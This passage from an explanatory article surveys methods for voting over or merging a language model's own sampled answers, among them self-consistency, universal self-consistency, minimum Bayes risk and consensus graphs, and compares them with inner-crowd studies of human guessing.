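# Self-consistency and voting over a model's own answers when no answer key exists

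## What does it mean to vote over a model's own answers?

Self-consistency means asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and tested it mostly on arithmetic and commonsense puzzles. It needs no extra training, second model or human judge, so it is easy to set up and tempting to use where nobody can look up the right answer, as with a forecast, a piece of advice or a moral dilemma.

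### How one model gives many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random, weighted by those probabilities. The model then computes the next scores from the text including that token, so a small early difference can lead to two quite different answers. One complete answer produced this way is called a sample.

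A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The probability of a token with score $z$ is proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, those become roughly 94% and 6% at 0.5, and 67% and 33% at 2. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

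Greedy decoding should give the same text on every run, and it nearly does. For the September 2025 Thinking Machines post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differ because computers round as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes a sum, and that order varies with the number of requests the server handles at once. With the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

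Raising the temperature makes a model's output vary much more. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero about 24% of repeated runs of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct texts, while at 0.7 almost every run did. Different texts can still end in the same answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting an economics exam, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 answered the same prompt twice, and the two derivations differed token by token but reached the same correct value.

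The request to R1 had specified temperature zero, a setting that R1 accepts but that has no effect. Other recent models don't allow the setting. Specifying a temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1.0 as the only permitted value. Anyone who votes over such a model's answers has to use the level of randomness its maker chose.

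Most of the useful variation comes from written reasoning. In 2022 researchers had to put worked examples in the prompt to get it, a technique they named chain-of-thought prompting. In Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning is always on. A model that reasons first can reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning, and the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of those chains. Greedy decoding follows only one chain. Suppose the most likely chain has a probability of 10% and ends in the answer 40, while twenty other chains, at 3% each, all end in 25. Greedy decoding may well return 40, but over many samples 25 will appear about six times as often.

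### Counting the votes

The procedure of Wang and colleagues has three steps. They prompted the model to reason in writing and to finish with a set phrase, "The answer is". They drew a number of samples at a temperature above zero. Then they threw the reasoning away, read off what followed the set phrase, and returned the most frequent result. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the final answers of $n$ samples, the method returns

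$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a).$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 when sample $i$ ended in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. Every sample counts equally. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability the model gave to its text, adjusted for length, but this did not help because those probabilities hardly differed between samples.

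Their best-known result is on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of them with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Across their experiments, most of the gain came from the first five or ten samples. These figures are now dated. On a subset of the same problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 2024 model, was right 93% of the time with a single sample.

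Wang and colleagues conjectured that voting helps because correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while faulty chains go wrong in different ways. In one of their examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. PaLM's greedy answer was 40, which fails to subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled chains reached 25, one by subtracting both stretches from 60 and the other by locating the second stop at mile 45.

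Whether the right answer wins a vote depends on how the errors are spread, not only on how many there are. Seven samples on Henry's trip might end in 25, 40, 25, 45, 40, 25 and 45. The right answer, 25, wins with three votes (43%) because the four wrong samples split evenly between 40 and 45. If all four had made the same mistake and answered 40, the model's accuracy per sample would still be three in seven, but the vote would return 40.

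Researchers use "majority vote" for whichever answer gets the most votes, even if it gets only 43%, which is strictly a plurality. The difference can matter a lot. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 samples on each of 500 competition mathematics problems from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The right answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it took more than half the samples on only 20%. The classical jury theorems concern voters choosing between two options, so they would miss more than half of the problems where the right answer was the most common. Ties need a separate rule, and *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) scores them as if a random draw among the tied answers had decided.

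"Self-consistency" also has an older, more ordinary meaning, which is answering alike in different contexts. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, tested OpenAI models for it with number sequences that several rules fit. After 7, 11, 15, the next number is 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, and 15 under another rule in their set. They asked a model for the next number, asked it separately for the rule, and checked whether the two replies matched. On average, the replies matched for 67% of the sequences with the weakest of three models and for 82% with the strongest, GPT-4. Random choice among valid answers would have given GPT-4 about 15%. Either 19 or 15 could pass, provided that the model's rule generated all four numbers. The study involved no voting, and its main tests ran at temperature zero. The two meanings have little in common,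 and Wang and colleagues distinguish their "consistency" from the one in earlier work.

### Producing a right answer and picking it

The voting formula does not depend on which answers are correct. Wang and colleagues needed an answer key, an independent record of the correct answers, to compute the 74.4%, but they consulted it only after the vote. A verifier is anything outside the samples that can be consulted before answering and can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. It need not contain the answer in advance. The proof checker Lean, for example, can check a proof that nobody has seen before.

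A vote is unnecessary when a verifier is available. If a model solves a problem on one try in a hundred, 250 independent samples have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{250}$, or about 92%, of including at least one correct answer, which the verifier will find. A vote over the same samples will almost certainly return a different answer, because two or three correct answers cannot outnumber a common wrong one.

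*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of drawing more samples with and without a verifier. On a set of real software faults, where each project's own tests served as the verifier, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the researchers had an answer key for grading, but the methods had no verifier to use. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. The best result from majority voting or from reward models, which are trained to score answers, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

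Bay and Yearick found the same split in the small model's 256 samples, with coverage at 88% and the vote at 45%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the usual name for this difference, the generation-verification gap. Coverage on such problems is a hypothetical score that a user could get with a perfect verifier but not with the samples alone.

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to the grade-school problems and judged over 90% of them sound. This suggests that the rare correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses and are worth picking out. By contrast, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a blinded audit in which only a small fraction of the selected samples with the correct number had a defensible derivation, though a verifier that checks only the final number would pass all of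 these samples.

Real verifiers also have faults. About 11% of the software problems that Brown and colleagues used had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In a set of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 rejected solutions that the set listed as correct. But even an imperfect test suite adds information from outside the model, which a vote over the model's own answers cannot do.

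### Three ways to lack an answer key

People turn to voting when they have neither a key nor a verifier, and they can be in that position for quite different reasons.

Some questions have a factual answer that nobody can check yet, such as whether a central bank will cut rates by March, or the birth year of a minor official whose records sit in an unread archive. An answer to such a question can be wrong in the everyday sense. Researchers can study these questions by waiting for the event, or by using questions they can already grade and hiding the answer key from the method, as Wang and colleagues in effect did. Results from the second approach may not carry over to unanswered questions, since the model's training text may cover answered questions better.

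Philosophers disagree about whether moral and other contested questions have correct answers that don't depend on a vote. Suppose a model is asked 100 times whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare her distress. The votes are easy to count, because each sample can end in yes or no. If 90 samples end in yes, that is solid evidence about the model, but whether it is also evidence about the ethics of lying depends on whether such an answer exists. Even philosophers who believe one does have no agreed method for finding it. Experimenters therefore have no answer key to score the vote against. They can use survey responses or a panel's judgments instead, but then the experiment measures how well the vote matches those people's views.

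Summaries and advice raise a different difficulty because many different answers can be good. Two excellent summaries of one report may not share a sentence, so the formula above would give each a single vote and every sample would tie. For this reason, Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and suggested that a good measure of agreement between texts might extend it. *Universal Self-Consistency with Large Language Models* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) instead has the model read its own answers and pick the one most consistent with the rest.

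Even a perfect count of the votes would not show that the winning answer is the only correct one. Bartsch and colleagues found that when a number sequence had several valid continuations, text-davinci-003, one of the models they tested, usually gave the ones it did not choose more probability than any invalid one. For the sequence 7, 11, 15, the answer 19 could win every vote, though 15 would be an equally correct continuation.

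Many real questions belong in more than one of these groups. Someone who asks a model whether to leave a job to care for a parent is asking for a forecast of how it would turn out, advice that could reasonably take several forms, and perhaps a judgment about what a son or daughter owes a parent.

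## How can votes be counted when no two answers are worded alike?

Suppose someone asks a model five times whether to leave a job to care for a parent, and three of the five replies recommend staying, each in different words. To count those three as agreeing, a program needs a looser test than an exact match. Some researchers have the model decide which reply is typical. Others measure how similar the replies are, or write a new reply from their common points. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) sorts voting methods by how they define agreement and how much weight they give each sample. Most of the methods below weight all samples equally, so they differ mainly in how they define agreement.

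### Asking the model which answer is most consistent

Universal self-consistency (USC), a method from Chen and colleagues, lets the model decide what counts as agreement between its answers. A program puts all the samples in one prompt, asks the model to pick the most consistent one, and returns that sample unchanged. Nobody has to write rules for extracting the final answer from each sample or for deciding when two answers match. In one of their examples, the question called for a list, and no two samples gave the same one. The model picked the list whose items appeared most often in the other lists.

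Models in 2023 were often poor at judging whether an answer was correct. Chen and colleagues expected them to be better at identifying which answers agreed, and tested this on Google's PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Every selection method chose from the same eight sampled answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems and the percentage of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods.

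| Test | Model | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K | gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| MATH | PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| MATH | gpt-3.5-turbo | 33.2 | 38.0 | 38.1 |
| TruthfulQA | PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | not applicable | 67.7 |
| TruthfulQA | gpt-3.5-turbo | 79.8 | not applicable | 82.5 |

On mathematics, USC always came within a point of the ordinary vote. On a set of database queries, it scored 45.5% without running any code, about the same as the 45.6% from a vote that ran programs and compared their outputs. On TruthfulQA, which has free-form answers, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings judged whether each answer was truthful. By this measure, USC raised PaLM 2-L's score by 5.6 points and gpt-3.5-turbo's by 2.7. Picking one of gpt-3.5-turbo's eight samples at random scored 80.6%, so selection accounts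 for only about two of its 2.7 points.

More samples did not always help. On GSM8K, USC was less accurate with 16 samples than with eight, and its choices matched the ordinary vote less often. Chen and colleagues suggested that the models handled long prompts badly and counted imperfectly. The order of the samples mattered little. Over five random orders, PaLM 2-L's accuracy on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

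One test used long government reports and scored summaries by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one an expert wrote. Greedy decoding scored 38.8. Universal self-consistency (USC), which prompts the model to pick the most consistent of its own summaries, scored 40.2. When the prompt asked for the most detailed summary instead, the score rose to 42.4. Choosing this way is no longer a vote, because the most detailed summary may be unlike all the others.

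### Scoring each answer by its likeness to the rest

A program can also do the comparing itself if it has a number for how alike any two answers are. Write $s(y_i, y_j)$ for the similarity of samples $i$ and $j$. The program returns the sample with the highest average similarity to the whole set:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(y_i, y_j).$$

Translation researchers have used this rule for over twenty years under the name minimum Bayes risk decoding. Each answer has a loss that grows with its difference from the right answer, and its risk is the expected loss when the right answer is treated as a random draw from the model's own output. Calculating the risk exactly would require every possible answer and its probability, so in practice researchers estimate it by averaging the loss over the samples.

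The majority vote is a special case, as Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *It's MBR All the Way Down*. If $s$ equals 1 when two samples end in the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the sum counts the samples that share an answer with sample $i$, which is the number of votes for that answer. The seven answers to the question about Henry's bicycle trip were 25, 40, 25, 45, 40, 25 and 45. Each sample that ends in 25 scores 3/7 and each of the others scores 2/7, so 25 wins, as it did in the vote.

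The same seven answers have a different winner under a different similarity measure. If $s$ is minus the squared difference, so that closer numbers count as more alike, 40 wins because its squared differences from the seven answers add up to 725, against 1,250 for both 25 and 45. This is a bad measure for a word problem, where an answer that is 5 miles off is just as wrong as one that is 15 miles off. It would suit a forecast of how many seats a party will win, where a close answer is better than a distant one.

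Texts can agree in some parts and differ in others. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (Jain, Deoras and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three short programs meant to remove from one string every character that occurs in another. The first program removes the right characters but returns a list instead of a string. The second returns a string but removes nothing. The third gets both things right. No two programs do the same thing, so a vote on whole programs is a three-way tie. But the third program removes the same characters as the first and returns a string like the second, while the first two have neither point in common. The third therefore has the highest average agreement and wins, even though the other two programs are wrong.

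Jain and colleagues prove that this works whenever some sample has the most common value on every point that matters, but they have to assume that the most common value is the right one. If no sample has all the most common values, the rule can miss the best sample available.

A program usually can't list the points that matter, so Jain and colleagues counted the distinct words two answers share as a crude substitute. OpenAI's Codex-davinci-002 solved 43.5% of the HumanEval programming problems with a random sample and 53.9% with one selected this way. The gains on ordinary prose were much smaller, perhaps because shared words distinguished good answers from bad ones far better in code. On news summaries, for example, ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, rose from 19.7 to 21.0.

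Later methods compare meanings with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer by its average cosine similarity to the others and trains models on the results. Before scoring, it groups the answers into clusters and discards all but the largest cluster, because a few off-topic answers can distort the averages.

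Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, get the vectors from the model that wrote the answers. They append six special tokens to each finished answer, and the model's internal state at those tokens, averaged, becomes the answer's vector. They train only these six tokens, in such a way that answers with the same conclusion get similar vectors. If $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of answers $i$ and $j$, the score of answer $i$ among $N$ is

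$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}.$$

The exponential makes close matches count for more. Suppose one answer has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two others, and another has 0.5 to both. Their plain averages are equal, but the first scores about 3.6 and the second 2.7. An answer inside a tight group therefore scores higher than one halfway between groups. A variant estimates the size of the largest group and scores each answer only against that many of its nearest neighbours.

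### How the measure picks the winner

The choice of measure matters most when the answers disagree about what to do. The table below shows five invented replies to a person whose father needs care. The second column gives the average number of distinct words that a reply shares with each of the other four. The third gives the number of them that make the same recommendation about the job.

| Reply | Average shared words | Same recommendation |
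|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave your job and care for your father at home. | 2.75 | 1 of 4 |
| 2. Leave your job and move in with your father. | 2.25 | 1 of 4 |
| 3. Keep your job and hire a carer. | 2.00 | 2 of 4 |
| 4. Stay at work; a nurse can visit. | 0.50 | 2 of 4 |
| 5. Don't resign. Ask for shorter hours and paid help. | 1.00 | 2 of 4 |

If votes are counted by shared words, the winner is reply 1, which recommends resigning. If they are counted by recommendation, replies 3, 4 and 5 tie, and all three recommend keeping the job. Reply 3 wins if shared words within that group break the tie. The two replies in favour of leaving do well on shared words because they happen to be phrased alike. Reply 1 still wins if each count is divided by the number of distinct words in the pair, so length is not the cause.

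The second measure also depends on a choice, because it counts shorter hours as a way of keeping the job. If reply 5 had its own category, there would be two votes for leaving, two for staying and one for shorter hours, so leaving and staying would tie. The right grouping depends on what the person wants to know, so it can't be determined from the five texts alone.

Off-the-shelf embeddings can give similar vectors to two texts on the same subject even if they reach opposite conclusions, so they don't solve the problem. Oh and Lee tested this on MATH problems with Llama 3.1 8B by replacing their own vectors with those from a standard sentence-embedding model and keeping the same selection procedure. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 43.9%. A single sample scored 39.4%, so most of the benefit came from training the vectors to reflect the conclusion.

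Averages have another weakness when good answers come in distinct kinds. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The prompt tells the model to provide either repair steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Of six candidate replies, two give steps, three are emails and one mixes the two. The standard method picks the mixed reply because it partly resembles all the others.

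To see how common this is, they had a model write 25 replies of each kind, such as a sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table, to 3,000 prompts. They checked whether the overall winner would also have won among replies of its own kind. It did in only 36.3% of cases with one widely used similarity measure and 48.3% with another. A mixed reply is not always a mistake, though. If half the samples favour one treatment and half another, "it could be either" may be the most useful thing to tell a patient.

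### Writing a new answer from the shared parts

All of these methods return one of the samples, but sometimes the answer with the lowest risk is not among them. For example, if the loss on Henry's trip is measured by squared distance, the best answer is the average, 35, which is not one of the samples. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) presents a method that computes the lowest-risk answer directly when answers have a known structure, whether or not the model produced that answer.

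For ordinary prose, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, build a "consensus graph" from five answers to the same prompt. They line up the answers' words with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. Runs of words that appear in all five answers become fixed points. Where the answers differ between these points, a second model groups the alternatives that have the same meaning. The program then keeps every piece that appears in at least a chosen share of the answers, so a threshold of 0.5 requires three answers out of five. Finally, the second model repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if the remaining pieces are too fragmentary to make sense.

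In one illustration, three short biographies of a footballer agree on his birth year, his nationality and a career in Europe, but differ on other details. A new biography contains only what they agree on.

Being able to decline helped on questions that have no good answer. One test asked for scientific references supporting false claims. Samples from Qwen2.5-72B complied 76% of the time on average. Choosing the most central sample barely changed the rate (75%), since this method can't decline unless one of the samples does. Asking a model to write a consensus of the samples lowered it to 33%, and the consensus graph with a threshold of 0.5 lowered it to 11%. On questions with a false assumption built in, the graph lowered the rate from 25% to 11%, while the consensus written without the graph raised it to 33%. QwQ-32B, a dedicated reasoning model, had a rate of only 4% on those questions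 but supplied references for false claims 83% of the time.

Merging works best when the parts of an answer can stand alone, like the facts in a biography. Ghosh and colleagues don't recommend it for mathematical reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. When they also tried graphs for creative writing, the shared passages averaged about two words, which leaves little to build a story from. The average for biographies was nearly eight.

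For long research reports, merging several attempts may work better than selecting one. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares an AI agent that writes a new answer from several attempts with a variant that must pick one attempt. The merging agent did much better on open-ended research tasks, which the paper attributes to good material being scattered across the attempts. It could also reach a correct solution when every attempt was wrong.

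Such a result might not come from combining the attempts. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) points out that a model that reads four candidate solutions and then gives the right answer may have picked one, combined several, or solved the problem from scratch. Only a comparison with the same model working without the candidates can show whether they helped. A fresh solve is less likely with the consensus graph, because the second model only tidies up text from the samples. In a check of 25 biographies, that step dropped one claim and added none.

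### How the newer methods compare with USC

Oh and Lee ran the most direct comparison, with ten samples per question. Using Llama 3.1 8B, their method averaged 72.3% on six short-answer tests, about the same as the majority vote (72.2%) and ahead of USC (67.7%). On tests with longer answers, it scored only slightly higher than USC, 65.2 against 64.8. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the two methods were nearly equal on short answers (82.6% against 82.5% for USC), and USC trailed by less than a point on long ones. USC added between 7% and 18% to the running time, while their method added less than 1%.

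They also checked how often each method's choice belonged to the largest group of agreeing samples. For long answers, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify that group. With the 70B model, their method chose from the largest group 97% of the time on average, compared with 90% for USC and 86% for a random choice. The high figure for random choice shows that the samples already mostly agreed.

With the 70B model on the free-form version of TruthfulQA, USC chose truthful answers more often than Oh and Lee's method did (50.6% against 48.8%), but it chose answers from the largest group less often (86.5% against 94.1%). Better counting therefore can't explain USC's lead in truthfulness. Oh and Lee suggest that such gains come from biases in how a method scores answers. One plausible reason in USC's case is that a model asked for the most consistent answer also favours the one that seems best. That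 may suit someone who only wants a good answer, but it is a drawback for anyone using the vote to find out what the model usually says.

USC also performs poorly with large numbers of samples. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, sampled up to 256 answers per question, clustered the answers' embeddings and returned the answer nearest the centre of the largest cluster. This method beat a random choice by up to 17 points on mathematics and 4 on programming. It generally kept improving or levelled off as samples were added, while USC often got worse. With a Llama model, USC lost about two points on HumanEval, and on tasks with long answers there were eventually too many samples to fit into one prompt.

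Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested cluster voting and USC on three small models with up to 64 samples per prompt. Cluster voting improved accuracy on mathematics by 10 to 29 points. On open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice or explanations, voting added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale. Almost all 64 answers to a typical open-ended prompt fell into one cluster, which left little to choose between. The models had only two or three billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems, although a 7-billion-parameter model's answers clustered just as tightly. Some of these clusters may also have contained opposing recommendations on the same subject, which an embedding can fail to separate.

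### What a better score measures

The gains on HumanEval are the easiest to interpret, because software tests decide whether a program works. But in Oh and Lee's experiment with the 70B model, USC lowered the pass rate from 82.3% for a single sample to 79.9%. Advice and summaries can't be tested this way, so researchers score them against a reference text or ask another model to grade them.

Scoring against a reference text rewards resemblance to one particular way of answering. The expert summaries in the government-report test run to about 500 words, and a detailed summary has more chances to share words with them. This may be part of why asking for the most detailed one worked so well. Results can also improve on one measure and worsen on another. When Chen and colleagues summarised television episodes, USC raised ROUGE-1 from 30.6 to 31.7 but slightly lowered a score that compares meanings,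 from 58.7 to 58.3.

The risk is greater when similar measures are used to pick the winner and to grade it. According to Bertsch and colleagues, choosing answers by a given measure generally improves that measure more than any other, and the chosen answers reflect its faults. Selection by BLEU, a common word-overlap score for translations, favours short sentences. Selection by COMET, another measure, leads to more mistakes in names and numbers, which COMET is not very sensitive to. In one translation study they cite, people did not prefer the settings with the highest automatic score.

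Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a language model to measure the similarity between answers and got better results than with word overlap or embeddings. But the two benchmarks they used, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, are also usually graded by language models, so part of the improvement may come from choosing answers that such graders tend to score highly.

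Eikema and colleagues' results on the same benchmarks show how fragile these scores can be. When they changed the standard method to ignore pairs of answers that were too dissimilar, a 13-billion-parameter model's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 76.3% to 90.0% on single-turn MT-Bench questions. The same change lowered the win rate from 71.3% to 70.0% on multi-turn conversations and made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. A model that small probably didn't give better answers than GPT-4o 90% of the time. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter model, and Eikema and colleagues note that such judges may favour longer or more elaborate answers.

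In the biography tests of Ghosh and colleagues, declining to answer earns a perfect score for accuracy and zero for the number of correct facts. The rule makes some sense, because when the consensus graph led to a refusal, only 31% of the claims in the samples had support on average, compared with 68% overall. But a method can still raise its accuracy score by saying less, so the two scores have to be read together.

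Human ratings can show whether people share a judge model's preferences. Ahmed and Elafifi each graded 100 open-ended answers without seeing the judge's scores. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with the judge's, slightly higher than the 0.73 between the two of them. The raters and the judge broadly agreed on which answers read well, but the ratings don't show whether someone who followed the advice would have been glad of it.

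## Does asking one mind twice work like asking two people?

When the answer is a number, such as a forecast of how many seats a party will win, the simplest way to combine several answers is to average them. This can work very well with guesses from different people. At a country fair in 1906, about 800 visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton calculated that their mean guess was 1,197 lb, just 1 lb below the true weight.

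Psychologists have since asked whether one person can get the same benefit by averaging several guesses of their own. They call these guesses an inner crowd. Repeated samples from one language model resemble an inner crowd, so the experiments on people give some idea of what to expect from the samples.

### What averaging removes

Imagine someone who could answer the same question endlessly, forgetting each guess before making the next. The guesses would scatter around a centre. The distance from that centre to the truth is the person's bias, and the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from the centre. If $n$ guesses are independent, their mean has

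$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}.$$

Extra guesses shrink only the variance term.

Suppose the United States has 30% of the world's airports, and Anna's guesses at this figure centre on 40% with a variance of 36. One guess has an expected squared error of 100 + 36 = 136. Averaging two guesses reduces the error to 118, and averaging ten reduces it to 103.6, but averaging more guesses can never bring it below 100.

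Ben's guesses have the same variance as Anna's but centre on 26%, so his bias is −4 and hers is 10. If they guess once each, the mean of their guesses has a bias of 3 and a variance of 18, so its expected squared error is 27. That is far lower than the 118 for two guesses from Anna, and lower than the 34 for two guesses from Ben.

Their biases partly cancel because they have opposite signs. If Anna's guess were averaged with one from Carla, whose guesses centre on 46%, the mean would have a bias of 13 and an expected squared error of 187, worse than Anna alone. But for pairs chosen at random, two people do better on average than one person asked twice, as long as people's biases differ at all. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, whether the guesses come from one person or several.

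The error of a mean can never exceed the average error of the guesses that went into it, whatever those guesses are. Arithmetic guarantees this, so an experiment has to show something more, for example that the mean of a person's two guesses is more accurate than the first guess, which may well be the better of the two.

### Asking people a second time

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions. Every answer was a percentage, such as the share of the world's airports in the United States or the share of its own oil that Saudi Arabia consumes. They then unexpectedly asked everyone for a second, different guess at each question, 255 of them immediately after the first round and the other 173 three weeks later.

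In both groups, the average of the two guesses had a lower squared error than the first guess. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 2.5% to 10.4% when people guessed again immediately, and 11.6% to 20.4% when they guessed again after three weeks. The second guesses alone were worse than the first, so people had evidently not looked up the answers in between.

Vul and Pashler concluded that a person's guess is something like a random draw from an internal probability distribution over the answers they find plausible. If people instead had one best estimate and only added noise to it when asked for another, averaging the two would have made their answers worse.

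To put a value on the extra guess, they compared it with a guess from somebody else. When $N$ guesses come from $N$ different people, the part of the error that averaging can remove falls to $1/N$ of its original size. For $N$ guesses from one person, Vul and Pashler used

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda(N-1)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the worth of each further guess as a fraction of another person's guess. If $\lambda$ is 1, asking yourself again is as good as asking someone else, and if it is 0, asking again is useless. They put $\lambda$ at about a tenth for an immediate second guess and about a third after three weeks. Two guesses by one person were thus worth about 1.1 people, or 1.3 with the delay.

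In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students at the University of Leuven, 471 in the immediate group and 140 in the delayed one. They registered their analysis plan before collecting data. The table gives the mean squared errors from both studies.

| Study and timing | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Reduction from first guess |
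|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

The average was again more accurate than either guess, but its gain over the first guess was almost the same whether the second guess came immediately (48 points) or three weeks later (50 points). The delay increased the gain over the second guess, though the original data had shown no clear difference on that comparison. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that a second guess helps a little, but much weaker evidence that waiting for it helps more.

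### How many people is one person worth?

Neither study asked anyone for more than two guesses. A much larger dataset came from a Dutch casino chain, which ran a guessing competition in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors estimated how many small objects were in a large container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guessers shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed all 1.2 million guesses, using logarithms because the guesses ranged so widely. About 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

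The average of five guesses by one person was about as accurate as the average of single guesses by 1.4 to 1.7 different people. For ten guesses, the equivalent was 1.6 to 2.0 people. Extrapolating to infinitely many guesses gave only 1.6 to 2.1 people.

Vul and Pashler's formula doesn't allow for such a ceiling. With $\lambda$ at a third, it would make ten guesses worth four people, and the value would keep rising. Van Dolder and van den Assem's account of the ceiling divides the error of each guess into three parts. One is a bias $\mu$ that the whole population shares. Another is a personal bias, which varies between people with variance $\tau^2$. The rest is random noise, which varies from guess to guess with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared errors are then

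$$\text{one guess each from } T \text{ people: } \mu^2 + \frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{T}$$

$$t \text{ guesses from one person: } \mu^2 + \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{t}.$$

As $t$ grows, the noise disappears from the second expression but the personal bias stays. The two expressions then match when $T = 1 + \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Players also got better with practice, so van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each person's guesses to remove that effect. This lowered the ceiling $T$ to about 1.5 people, so the variance of personal bias was about twice that of noise.

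Everyone in the competition was looking at the same glass. When people draw on different knowledge, their personal biases should vary more, so another person's guess should be worth even more compared with a second guess from the same person.

The shared bias could also be large. In 2015 the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses, an average suited to such data, was 86% too high. Only about half of the individual guesses were further from the truth.

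The casino data also gave new support to waiting between guesses. When people entered two guesses at the same moment, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging cut the squared error by 16% to 18%. With more than five weeks between guesses, averaging cut it by about 30%. The correlation settled at around 0.5 after a few weeks. Players chose their own timing, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Even for infinitely long delays, with learning left out, the model's estimate was just under two people.

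### Telling people to doubt their first guess

If waiting works, it is because people forget their first line of thought. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, looked for a faster way to get the same benefit. They had students in Basel guess the dates of 40 events from the 16th to the 19th century, such as the discovery of electricity. Then 51 students simply guessed again. The other 50 saw their first guesses and were told to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, decide whether it was more likely too high or too low, and make another guess.

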